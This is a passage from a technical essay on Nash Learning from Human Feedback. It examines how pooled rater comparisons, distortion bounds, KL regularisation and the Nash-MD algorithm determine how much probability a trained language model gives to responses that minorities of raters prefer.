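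Being in the Smith set does not guarantee a response a share either. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses and no Condorcet winner, in which every contest is decided two to one. Response $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$, $y_3$ beats $y_4$ and $y_4$ beats $y_1$, so all four are in the Smith set. In addition, $y_2$ beats $y_4$ and $y_3$ beats $y_1$. In the only equilibrium, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ each have probability one third and $y_4$ has probability zero.

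Three equally large groups with the following rankings would produce exactly these results:

| Group | Ranking | Favourite appears |
|---|---|---|
| One third | $y_1, y_2, y_3, y_4$ | 33% |
| One third | $y_2, y_3, y_4, y_1$ | 33% |
| One third | $y_4, y_3, y_1, y_2$ | 0% |

Every rater ranks $y_3$ and $y_4$ next to each other, so the two responses are clones. The two groups whose favorite is some other response prefer $y_3$ to $y_4$. Composition consistency, one of the axioms that single out maximal lotteries, therefore requires the clones' combined probability of one third to go entirely to $y_3$. The last group gets its second choice instead of its first because the other two groups' preference determines which clone receives that probability.

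Liu and colleagues are more hopeful about large sets of responses. They note that, under some random models of majority contests, the Smith set almost always contains every response when there are many, so the equilibrium could in principle include them all. But it may include very few. Brandl and colleagues report simulations by Brandt and Seedig with up to 30 alternatives, in which maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four alternatives on average, under each of several assumptions about voters. Random dictatorship, by comparison, gives some probability to every alternative in almost all elections.

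### Changing what a win is worth

A developer who dislikes these shares might try to change the payoffs of the game. In standard NLHF, a response that 65% of raters prefer earns 0.65. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study games in which it earns $\Psi(0.65)$ instead, where $\Psi$ is some function that the developer chooses. They ask which functions keep the equilibrium inside the Smith set when there are no ties, a property they call Smith consistency. For functions that are continuous at one half, the answer is exactly those that satisfy

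$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12) \quad\text{for all } t, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \quad\text{for } t < \tfrac12.$$

The equation means that, relative to the payoff for a tie, one player's gain from a comparison equals the other's loss. The inequality means that losing a majority is worse than a tie. Many functions satisfy both conditions, including the log-odds $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$, which turns the game into ordinary reward maximisation when raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Shi and colleagues show that a payoff that depends only on which response won the majority is also Smith consistent, although it isn't continuous.

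They also point out that some preference models in use do not guarantee that the two estimates for a pair, one for each order of the responses, add up to 1. If the estimates don't add up to 1, the equation fails and the trained policy may give responses from outside the Smith set. A developer can prevent this by running the model in both orders and averaging the results.

Smith consistency still allows many different payoffs. In a three-response cycle, the three-response rule still applies to these payoffs, except that each margin is replaced by the difference between the winner's payoff and the payoff for a tie. For the groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, the rule gives the following probabilities.

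| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters (standard NLHF) | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Log-odds | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| Cube of the majority margin | 78% | 5% | 17% |
| Majority winner only | 33% | 33% | 33% |

None of these payoffs gives A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and no payoff that increases with the share of raters could. B's probability depends on the payoff when C beats A with 60% of the vote, and C's depends on the payoff when A beats B with 65%. If a larger majority never receives a smaller payoff, C appears at least as often as B, even though more raters like B best. B would appear more often than C only if the developer made a 65% win worth less than a 60% win.

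### Aiming for chosen shares

Shi and colleagues also ask whether any payoff can make the equilibrium match a distribution that the developer has chosen in advance. They take the idea from Xiao and colleagues, who argued that a model should not ignore a 49% minority. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards $r(y)$, the target that Xiao and colleagues proposed is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}.$$

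With two responses, this gives each one the share of raters who prefer it. With more than two, if raters rank the responses as in the Luce model, it gives each one the share of raters who rank it first.

Neither standard NLHF nor any Smith-consistent payoff can reach this target, because the Bradley-Terry model always produces a Condorcet winner unless there is a tie for the highest reward. Shi and colleagues prove that giving up Smith consistency doesn't help either, if the payoffs must meet some practical requirements. A response's payoff against itself must be a fixed amount $C$, and response $i$'s payoff against a different response $j$ must be $f(\pi^*_i/\pi^*_j)$, where $f$ is a smooth function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing the two responses reveals exactly this ratio. Neither $C$ nor $f$ may depend on the target or on the number of responses $n$, and the target must be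 the only equilibrium.

If the target is the only equilibrium, it has to earn the same amount against every response that the opponent could give. With five or more responses, the only smooth functions that can meet this condition for every possible target have the form

$$f(x) = u + v\log x + \frac{w}{x},$$

where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are constants. Against response $j$, the target then earns

$$\text{constant} \;-\; v\log\pi^*_j \;+\; \big(C - u + w(n-1)\big)\,\pi^*_j,$$

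where the constant is the same for every $j$. For the whole expression to be the same for every $j$, $v$ must be zero and $C$ must equal $u - w(n-1)$. Since $C$ can't depend on $n$, $w$ must be zero too. That leaves a game in which every comparison pays the same amount, so every policy is an equilibrium and the target is not the only one.

The proof also shows that the impossibility comes from requiring a payoff that doesn't depend on $n$. If the payoff may depend on $n$, the developer can set $f(x) = -1/x$ and $C = n - 1$, and the target becomes an equilibrium. Shi and colleagues give this solution but consider it impractical, because $n$, the number of responses a language model could write, is enormous and unknown. Their theorem doesn't rule out other ways of reaching the target. Xiao and colleagues reach it by modifying the RLHF objective, without using a game between two policies.

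When majorities run in a cycle, NLHF mixes several responses because any one of them alone would lose to another. Their probabilities are set so that no other response beats the mixture. A group's favourite is included if it helps achieve this, so the group's size affects the result only through the margins by which responses beat each other. A developer who wants the favourite of 35% of raters to appear 35% of the time has to add that as a separate requirement.

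## What pooled percentages hide

Raters affect the equilibrium policy only through the margins between responses, and each margin comes from a single percentage. If 60% of raters prefer a secular response to a religious one, the preference model captures only that percentage, not how much the choice mattered to each rater or who the raters were. This can hurt a minority if its members care far more about the choice than the majority does, or if they make up a smaller share of the raters than of the model's users.

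### Strength of preference

Raters can split 50/50 between two responses because nobody cares and everyone picked at random, or because half of them feel strongly about one response and half about the other. In the first case, the developer can give either response without disappointing anyone. In the second, either response badly disappoints half the raters. Halpern and colleagues point out that a developer with one comparison per rater cannot distinguish these populations, and so cannot favour a response that everyone finds acceptable over one that divides people.

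With three responses, even splits can also hide a compromise. In each row below, half the raters hold the first ranking and half the second.

| First half | Second half | Everyone's second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C, B, A | B |
| B, A, C | C, A, B | A |
| A, C, B | B, C, A | C |

Every comparison in all three populations is split 50/50. A developer would have to choose B in the first population, A in the second and C in the third to avoid giving either half its last choice, but the preference model would be the same for all three. Every policy is then an equilibrium, so NLHF doesn't determine which one to choose.

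Uneven splits among raters cause trouble even for a developer who only wants the greatest average benefit. Suppose 55% of comparisons favour the secular response on the parent's prompt about a grandparent's death, and each rater follows a Bradley-Terry model with her own rewards. Every rater might pick the secular response 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.20 in its favour. Or 60% of raters might pick it 90% of the time and the other 40% only 2.5% of the time, which gives the same total, since $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.025 = 0.55$. The reward gaps are then 2.20 for the larger group and −3.66 for the smaller one, with an average of −0.15. In the second case, the religious response is better on average, but the equilibrium policy still always gives the secular one.

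This happens because choice percentages level off. A rater chooses her preferred response 98% of the time when the reward gap is 4, and a gap of 8 can add at most two points, so her choices can't show that her stake has doubled. Halpern and colleagues note that such ambiguous cases exist unless choice probabilities are a linear function of reward gaps. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if there are at least two responses and two types of rater, and choice probabilities vary continuously with rewards, no method can learn from anonymous comparisons how the responses rank by average reward.

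### How much average benefit can be lost

A developer might still get close to the greatest average benefit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how close with a quantity called distortion, which they adapt from voting theory. They put each rater's benefit $u_i(y)$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that she chooses between responses with probability

$$P_i(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y) - u_i(y'))\big).$$

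The number $\eta$ is the sharpness of her choices. When it is small she chooses almost at random, and when it is very large she nearly always picks the response that is better for her, even if the difference is slight. Let $W(\pi)$ be the average benefit across raters under policy $\pi$. The distortion of a training method that produces $\pi$ is

$$\sup_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\max_{\pi'} W(\pi')}{W(\pi)},$$

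the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average to the average that raters actually get. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that raters might get only half of what was possible.

With unlimited comparisons and no pull towards the reference model, the distortion of NLHF is at most

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}} = \big(\tfrac12 + o(1)\big)\,\eta,$$

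where $o(1)$ stands for a term that vanishes as $\eta$ grows. Gölz and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee anything lower from one comparison per rater. For RLHF the distortion lies between about $\eta$ and a multiple of $\eta^2$, and the upper bound is exactly the square of the bound for NLHF.

| Sharpness $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Upper bound for NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF |
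|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof for NLHF uses the fact that the equilibrium policy does not lose to any rival, including the policy $\hat\pi$ with the greatest average benefit. For benefits $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, a linear expression bounds the rater's choice probability from above:

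$$\sigma\big(\eta(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\big(\tfrac14 u - \ell v\big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12}{\eta}.$$

Averaging over raters and over the responses of the two policies gives

$$0 \;\le\; P(\pi^* \succ \hat\pi) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\big(\tfrac14 W(\pi^*) - \ell\, W(\hat\pi)\big).$$

So $W(\hat\pi)/W(\pi^*)$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which is the bound above. RLHF picks the response with the highest average win rate against the sampled alternatives, and that response may lose to $\hat\pi$ in a direct comparison. The proof for RLHF therefore has to use the average alternative as an intermediate step, which introduces the same factor twice.

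RLHF does much worse when the policy has to stay close to the reference model. Gölz and colleagues describe a population in which a large majority likes response C best, likes A a little and gets nothing from B, while a tiny minority likes only B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. With $\eta = 10$, two minority raters in 10,000 are enough for B to do slightly better than A against C, so B gets a higher reward. If the reference model almost never gives C, and the policy may not move far enough to change that, RLHF settles on B. The average benefit of A is then about 500 times that of B. NLHF would favour A, because it uses the direct comparison between A and B, which A wins by roughly 73 to 27. In this setting, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $\eta$, while NLHF's bound stays the same as long as it is compared with policies equally close to the reference model.

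### What the bound leaves a small group

The population behind the lower bound matters more for fairness than the bound itself. It consists of a small minority who care intensely about one response and a large majority who barely care. Take $\eta = 10$, and suppose 9% of raters value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 91% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.02. Raters in the majority pick A 45% of the time, since they have so little at stake, and raters in the minority pick it almost always. Against any other response, A then wins

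$$0.09 \times 0.99995 + 0.91 \times 0.450 \approx 49.96\%$$

of comparisons. A loses every contest by a hair, so the equilibrium policy never gives it. The average benefit is 0.018, whereas always giving A would yield 0.09, nearly five times as much. The minority gets nothing, although its gain from A would far outweigh the majority's loss.

With a slightly larger minority, every pair of responses would split exactly 50/50. The developer could not tell which response is the special one, and with many responses any guess would probably be wrong. Gölz and colleagues use this version to show that no rule can do better from one comparison per rater.

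The 9% of raters in the minority can almost match the other 91% because raters in the majority answer nearly at random. The majority's votes mostly cancel out, so the minority's consistent votes count for more. Older work on distortion assumes that voters always choose the option they prefer, however slight the preference, in which case A would lose by 91 to 9. Under that assumption, the distortion of every rule, even a randomized one, grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. No rule could then give a useful guarantee for a language model, which can write an enormous number of responses.

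The better guarantee therefore relies on raters hesitating when they have little at stake, but hesitation is an imperfect sign of low stakes. A rater may always choose the response with fewer typing errors while hardly caring about them. The model also gives all raters the same sharpness, but someone working quickly or in a second language will choose less consistently than a careful native speaker with the same stakes. A group of such raters will have less influence on the percentages.

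Even a distortion of 1 would not protect a small group. When everyone has the same amount at stake, as on the parent's prompt, always siding with the majority produces the greatest average benefit, and the minority gets nothing.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, therefore define each group's distortion as the average benefit its members would get from the best fixed policy for them, divided by the average benefit they actually get. They measured it with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned the ratings into benefits, simulated one comparison per person to train each policy, and evaluated the policies on people left out of training. The six overlapping groups were everyone and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

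| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, written answers |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF on pooled comparisons | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Picking at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| A policy that takes account of the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

With coffee, NLHF raised the average benefit above that of random choice but left several groups worse off. The second column comes from a parallel test in which a language model played sixteen personas and rated six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. Random choice did badly there partly because two of the answers were wrong, and all the personas had reason to reject them. Pooled votes helped most where raters largely agreed. The results show that the average can rise while a group ends up worse off, but not how often this happens with real chatbot answers. Coffee is a matter of taste, the personas are artificial, and Brodkey and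 colleagues chose some groups because their preferences were unusual.

### Who was asked

So far, the population has consisted of the raters, but the people who use a model may differ from them, and the equilibrium does not account for the difference. Each pooled share is an average of the groups' shares, weighted by how many comparisons each group supplied. If shares $P_1$ and $P_2$ of two groups prefer a response, overstating group 1's weight by $\delta$ shifts the pooled share by $\delta\,(P_1 - P_2)$. For example, if 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer a response, an error of ten percentage points in the weights shifts the pooled share by six points, which is enough to reverse any contest closer than 56 to 44.

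The example of English and Spanish speakers from Khalaf and colleagues shows what such shifts do to the whole policy. The two groups differ only over models 1 and 3: 80% of English speakers prefer model 1, and 80% of Spanish speakers prefer model 3. If $\alpha$ is the English share of the raters, the pooled margins are

$$m_{12} = 0.6, \qquad m_{23} = 0.6, \qquad m_{31} = 0.6\,(1 - 2\alpha).$$

When $\alpha$ is below one half, the three majorities form a cycle, and the three-response rule then gives models 1, 2 and 3 probabilities in the ratio $1 : (1-2\alpha) : 1$. When $\alpha$ is above one half, model 1 beats both others.

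| English share of raters | Probabilities of models 1, 2, 3 | English speakers who prefer the policy to model 1 | Spanish speakers who prefer the policy to model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 30% | 50% |
| 25% | 40%, 20%, 40% | 32% | 44% |
| 49% | 49.5%, 1%, 49.5% | 35% | 35% |
| 51% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 20% |

The policy's jump when the groups are equal in size matters if the mix of raters differs from the mix of users. Suppose 45% of users speak English but 55% of raters do. The trained policy always gives model 1, although 53% of users prefer model 3 to it. No other policy beats it among the raters, and the problem would not be visible in the pooled percentages.

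The results of RLHF also depend on which responses are sampled. Shirali and colleagues measured this effect on 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating people with different political leanings as different types. Changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions, about 20%. In one survey, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. With all options equally common, the Borda winner was only the second or third choice of Republicans, of Democrats and of everyone else. A modest change in the sampling put a different option first. NLHF largely avoids this problem, but it is still as sensitive to the choice of raters as in the example above.

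Outsiders can rarely check how well a pool of raters matches a model's users. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, note that developers typically collect comparisons without keeping rater identifiers. Even in a well-matched pool, raters would disagree. The LMArena voters were users themselves and wrote their own prompts, yet their language groups disagreed about some models. Hiring raters who resemble users would give each group its proper weight but would not remove such disagreements.

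If the developer knows each rater's group and each group's share of users, it can correct the weights. But if Spanish speakers make up 5% of raters and half of users, each of their votes has to count 19 times as much as an English speaker's, which also magnifies chance errors in their answers. Weighting can't help a group that has no raters. A pool that matches the users by language may still misrepresent them by age or religion.

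### Repeated and paired comparisons

The cheapest way to learn about strength of preference is to ask the same rater again. Repeats would distinguish the two populations that both favoured the secular response in 55% of comparisons. Raters who all lean the same way would repeat their earlier choice about half the time, while those in the divided population would do so 87% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies repeated comparisons together with an option to abstain. Developers can use both to examine whether a split comes from lasting differences between raters, from raters who had no real preference but had to choose, or from both. A real rater may remember her first answer, so the second request should come much later or in a different order.

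Repeats also allow a developer to estimate how widely raters differ. If $p_i$ is the probability that rater $i$ picks the secular response, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_i) = \mathbb{E}[p_i^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}[p_i]\big)^2,$$

and $\mathbb{E}[p_i^2]$ is the chance that one rater picks it twice. The variance is 0 when everyone leans the same way and 0.18 in the divided population. Shirali and colleagues use a model trained on pairs of answers from the same person to estimate this quantity. They then use it to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), a variant of RLHF that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a simulation with three types of rater, DPO favoured responses in the middle, while the greatest average reward lay to either side. The corrected method moved towards those two positions. The correction is only an approximation, so it improves the estimate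 of average benefit without making it exact.

Ge and colleagues show how much can be learned from two comparisons per rater under stronger assumptions. They describe each response by a list of features and each rater by a vector $\theta$ of length one, whose entries measure how much she cares about each feature. Her benefit from a response is the dot product of $\theta$ with its features. She prefers the first of two responses if $\theta \cdot q \ge 0$, where $q$ is the first response's features minus the second's.

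In this model, one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the greatest average benefit. Suppose the developer asks each rater a question in a random direction $q$, and records $q$ if she prefers the first response and $-q$ if she prefers the second. Averaged over the possible questions, a rater's record is a positive multiple of her $\theta$, and the multiple is the same for every rater because all the vectors have length one. The average over all raters therefore points in the direction of the average $\theta$, which determines how the responses rank by average benefit.

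This does not contradict the impossibility results of Gölz and colleagues and Shirali and colleagues, because giving every $\theta$ length one fixes in advance how much each rater cares overall, information that comparisons don't contain. The developer must also be able to write two responses that differ in any chosen direction.

Even then, one comparison per rater can't be used to measure how unequal the benefits are. Every question produces a 50/50 split if half the raters have preferences $\theta$ and half have the opposite preferences $-\theta$, but also if the raters' preferences point evenly in all directions. Asking each rater two questions distinguishes these populations, because a rater's first answer determines her second in the divided population, while answers about unrelated features are independent in the evenly spread one. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater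 identify the entire distribution of preferences, and that one is enough if raters respond only when their preference is strong. A developer could then choose a response using a criterion that penalises inequality between raters.

NLHF in its present form would not use such data, because its preference model averages all the answers on a pair regardless of who gave them. Gölz and colleagues prove that when raters supply two or more comparisons each, the same lower bound on distortion holds for any rule that gives little or no probability to a response that loses to all the others. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries are both such rules. In the example with a 9% minority, the equilibrium policy would still exclude A after a thousand comparisons per rater, since A would still win 49.96% of them. A developer who wants to act on strength of preference has to change both the game's payoffs and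 what raters are asked.

### Rankings of three and response times

Asking raters to pick the best of three responses also links several judgements by the same person. If half the raters rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, nobody picks B as the best, whereas indifferent raters would pick it a third of the time. Full rankings would show that B is everyone's second choice. Projects that collect rankings and then split them into anonymous pairs discard this information.

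According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed that asking people to pick the best of three options reveals nearly everything about a varied population, under suitable assumptions about the structure of its preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes a related argument by Chidambaram and colleagues, who recommend comparing three responses because systematic differences between groups can confound comparisons of two.

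Developers can also measure how long raters take to choose, which requires no extra questions. People tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better for them, so a fast choice suggests a strong preference. Halpern and colleagues mention work that uses response times to recover some of the information about preference strength that a choice alone leaves out. But long responses take longer to read, and some people read slowly. A developer who treated fast choices as strong preferences without adjusting for reading time would give slow readers less influence.

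### Feedback from every type of rater

Knowing which groups each rater belongs to can replace some of these additional questions. Brodkey and colleagues need only one comparison per rater if they know her groups both in training and when she later uses the model. Their policy can give different groups different responses, and the distortion bound for NLHF holds for every named group at once, even when the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the policy may give it, that group's distortion approaches 1. If the groups do not predict preferences, knowing them does not improve on the original worst case. The error in the guarantee depends on the number of raters from the group, so a group one tenth the size needs a pool about ten times as large for the same precision.

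Shirali and colleagues consider the richest case, in which one rater of every type labels every pair. The developer then knows exactly who disagreed with whom, and wants a single policy with the greatest average reward, apart from the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. Their solution keeps only the pairs on which all the types agree. If $\Delta_u$ is the reward gap between responses $y$ and $y'$ for type $u$, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, then

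$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all prefer } y)}{\Pr(\text{all prefer } y')} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}.$$

The unanimous pairs therefore look like the choices of one rater whose reward gap is the sum of everyone's. Dividing that sum by the number of types gives the average gap, so training on these pairs leads to the right policy if there are enough of them.

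The drawback is that most of the data on contested prompts goes unused. If two equally common types pick the secular response 90% and 2.5% of the time, they agree on only 12% of comparisons. Ten types that are each equally likely to pick either response all agree on about one comparison in 500. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, as DPO does, must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree if it is to converge to the right policy. Such a method will therefore learn most slowly about the prompts on which a minority differs from everyone else. They suggest instead learning a separate reward for each type and averaging the rewards, which uses all the data but requires more training and storage.

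However many comparisons raters make, though, they can't show where each group's reward scale begins, because adding the same amount to a type's reward for every response changes none of its choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards ranks responses the same way whatever amounts are added to each type's rewards. The max-min rule doesn't meet this requirement, and the response it picked for the parent's prompt changed with the starting point. A developer who wants to apply the rule has to ask raters how good a response is for them on a common scale, or choose a starting point for each group.

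## What training adds to the equilibrium

The equilibrium policy discussed so far depends only on the true share of raters who prefer one response over the other in each pair. In practice, developers penalize divergence from the reference model, estimate the shares with a neural network, and stop training after a limited number of steps. Any of these can make the responses a minority prefers more or less likely than they would be at the ideal equilibrium.

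### The regularised game

Munos and colleagues charge each player for moving away from the reference model:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The number $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty, like the coefficient of the KL term in the RLHF objective. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" gives two reasons for the penalty, neither of which concerns minorities: the preference model may be most accurate on responses like those the reference model writes, and developers may already know that the reference model is safe.

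The two players' payoffs still add up to 1, so the value of the game is still one half, but the game now has exactly one equilibrium. In a constant-sum game, if $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ were both equilibrium policies, each would be a best reply to the other as well as to itself. The penalty leaves only one best reply to any opponent, so $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ must be the same. That best reply has the same form as the optimal RLHF policy, with a win rate in place of the reward:

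$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau\big).$$

The policy appears on both sides because each response's win rate depends on the policy. When raters split 50/50 on every pair, all the win rates are equal and the equilibrium is the reference model. Without the penalty, every policy would be an equilibrium in that case.

The penalty also weakens the promise that no rival can win more than half the time. The equilibrium now guarantees only

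$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi') \ge \tfrac12 + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A random rater still prefers the equilibrium policy to the reference model at least half the time, but the equilibrium policy may lose to a policy further from the reference model. Gölz and colleagues' bound on lost average benefit likewise applies only to comparisons with policies equally close to the reference model.

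### A 60/40 split under the penalty

On the parent's prompt about a grandparent's death, 60% of raters prefer the secular response and 40% the religious one. Let $p$ be the probability of the secular response. Its win rate against the policy is $0.5p + 0.6(1-p)$, and that of the religious response is $0.4p + 0.5(1-p)$. The difference is 0.1 whatever the value of $p$, so

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{0.1}{\tau} + \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{secular})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{religious})}\right).$$

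| $\tau$ | Reference odds even | Reference odds 9 to 1 for the religious response | Reference odds 9 to 1 for the secular response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.109 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.232 | 0.961 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.9996 | 0.999995 |

The raters are the same in every cell, yet the religious response appears anywhere from almost never to 89% of the time. Without the penalty it would never appear, so any share the minority keeps is due to the reference model and $\tau$. The minority's size affects that share only by determining the majority's lead, which pushes the share down.

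A developer might try to choose $\tau$ so that the output matches the sizes of the groups. If a share $x$ of raters prefers the secular response, the 0.1 in the formula becomes $x - \tfrac12$. With even reference odds and $\tau = 0.25$, a 60% majority then gets 60% of the output and a 75% majority gets 73%, which is nearly proportional. But a response that every rater prefers gets only 88%, because the penalty keeps bad responses in the output as well as unpopular ones. The other 12% of the time, the model gives a response that nobody wants. And if the reference odds are 9 to 1 for the religious response, a 60% majority for the secular response gets only 14%.

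At the same $\tau$, RLHF pushes about four times as hard toward the majority response on this prompt, because a 60% share corresponds to a reward gap of 0.405. With $\tau = 0.1$ and even reference odds, RLHF leaves the religious response less than 2% of the output, compared with 27% under NLHF. However, developers tune $\tau$ separately for each method. Munos and colleagues chose 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for NLHF in their experiments. At those settings, NLHF would push harder than RLHF on a 60/40 split, and both would leave the minority response less than 0.1% of the output.

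Close contests are different because the policy no longer jumps from one response to the other when two raters in a hundred change sides. With even reference odds and $\tau = 0.008$, a 51% majority gets 78% of the output, a 52% majority gets 92%, and a 55% majority gets 99.8%. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* proves more generally that, in a family of regularised games that includes NLHF, the change in the equilibrium is at most proportional to the change in the preferences. A stronger penalty makes this bound tighter.

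### When the penalty changes the favourite

With three responses, the penalty can also change which one is most probable. In the example with five raters, blue is the Condorcet winner and red has the highest Borda score. If the reference model gives red, blue and green equally often, the regularised equilibrium is as follows:

| $\tau$ | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
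| 0.1 | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Blue beats red directly, but red does better than blue against green, which red beats unanimously. Against the policy as a whole, blue's win rate exceeds red's by $0.1 - 0.5\,\pi(\text{green})$, so blue leads only if green appears less than 20% of the time. A strong penalty keeps green in the mixture, which favours red, and the order reverses at a $\tau$ of about 0.43. A heavily regularised NLHF model can therefore rank the responses as the Borda rule does, even with a perfect preference model.

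### Where the reference odds come from

If the reference model determines how much a minority keeps, it matters whose views that model reflects. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a model trained only to predict text to a random dictatorship in which the "voters" are the people who wrote the training text, each counted in proportion to how much they wrote. A group that publishes little would then have low reference odds even if it has many raters. The analogy is loose because developers usually also train the reference model on example answers before collecting comparisons, and those answers reflect the views of the people who write them.

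The odds in the formula refer to whole answers, each of which a model can word in many ways. If raters care only whether a response is secular or religious, the formula applies to the total reference probability of all secular wordings against that of all religious ones. The maximal lottery is immune to clones, so without the penalty, exact copies of a response don't change how much probability a view receives. This immunity carries over only partly to the trained model, because with the penalty a view gains probability if the reference model produces it more often, in however many wordings.

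### Nash-MD, step by step

Munos and colleagues designed the Nash-MD algorithm to find the regularised equilibrium. MD stands for mirror descent, a method that updates probabilities by multiplying them instead of adding to them. Each round starts from a policy $\pi_t$, uses a learning rate $\eta$, and has three steps.

1. Blend the current policy with the reference model to form an opponent, $\bar\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}$.
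2. Find the share of raters who prefer each response to one drawn from this opponent, $P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)$.
3. Set the new policy to $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)\big)$.

On the parent's prompt, let $\ell_t$ be the logarithm of the odds of the secular response in round $t$. The three steps reduce to

$$\ell_{t+1} = (1-\eta\tau)\,\ell_t + \eta\tau\,\ell_{\mathrm{ref}} + 0.1\,\eta.$$

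The first two terms pull the odds back towards the reference model, and the last pushes them towards the majority. They balance at $\ell = \ell_{\mathrm{ref}} + 0.1/\tau$, the equilibrium found above. With even reference odds, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, the probability of the secular response is 52.5% after one round and 65.7% after ten, and it approaches 73.1%. Stopping early therefore leaves slightly more probability on the response this minority prefers.

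With a learning rate that shrinks over time, $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, the distance from the equilibrium after $T$ rounds satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

This result applies to the final policy. Many older methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium, while the individual policies may keep circling it. In a majority cycle, a model trained by such a method could end up giving mostly one response, even if it had favored each response at some point during training. To approximate the equilibrium, the developer would have to keep many old copies of the model and sample among them.

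The bound is weak when the penalty is small. For $\tau = 0.008$ and 10,000 rounds, it allows a KL divergence of 12.5, so the policy could still be very far from the equilibrium.

A language model also can't list every response, so developers use an approximation called Nash-MD-PG. For each prompt, the model writes a response $y$ and the opponent writes $y'$, choosing each word or part of a word from a blend of the current and reference models' predictions. Training then changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

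$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Big(P(y \succ y'\mid x) - \tfrac12 - \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big).$$

This makes $y$ more likely if raters tend to prefer it to $y'$ by enough to outweigh the penalty. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this version.

The developer chooses how much of the reference model to blend into the opponent. With a weight of 0, the model plays against itself. With a weight of 1, it always faces the reference model and learns to give the responses that raters most often prefer to the reference model's. Apart from the penalty, this is the Borda rule with alternatives drawn from the reference model. In the colour example, red would be the best reply to an opponent that gives each colour a third of the time. Munos and colleagues don't expect either extreme to converge reliably to the equilibrium.

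Later methods mostly keep the same target and change how training approaches it. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, IPO-MD, MPO and EGPO all seek the same regularised equilibrium as Nash-MD, and MTPO and INPO also optimise the average preference. EGPO, for example, takes a trial step before each real update to reduce circling around the equilibrium. A better algorithm of this kind could make the outcome for a minority more predictable, but if it converges, it will reach the same shares.

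### Errors in the preference model

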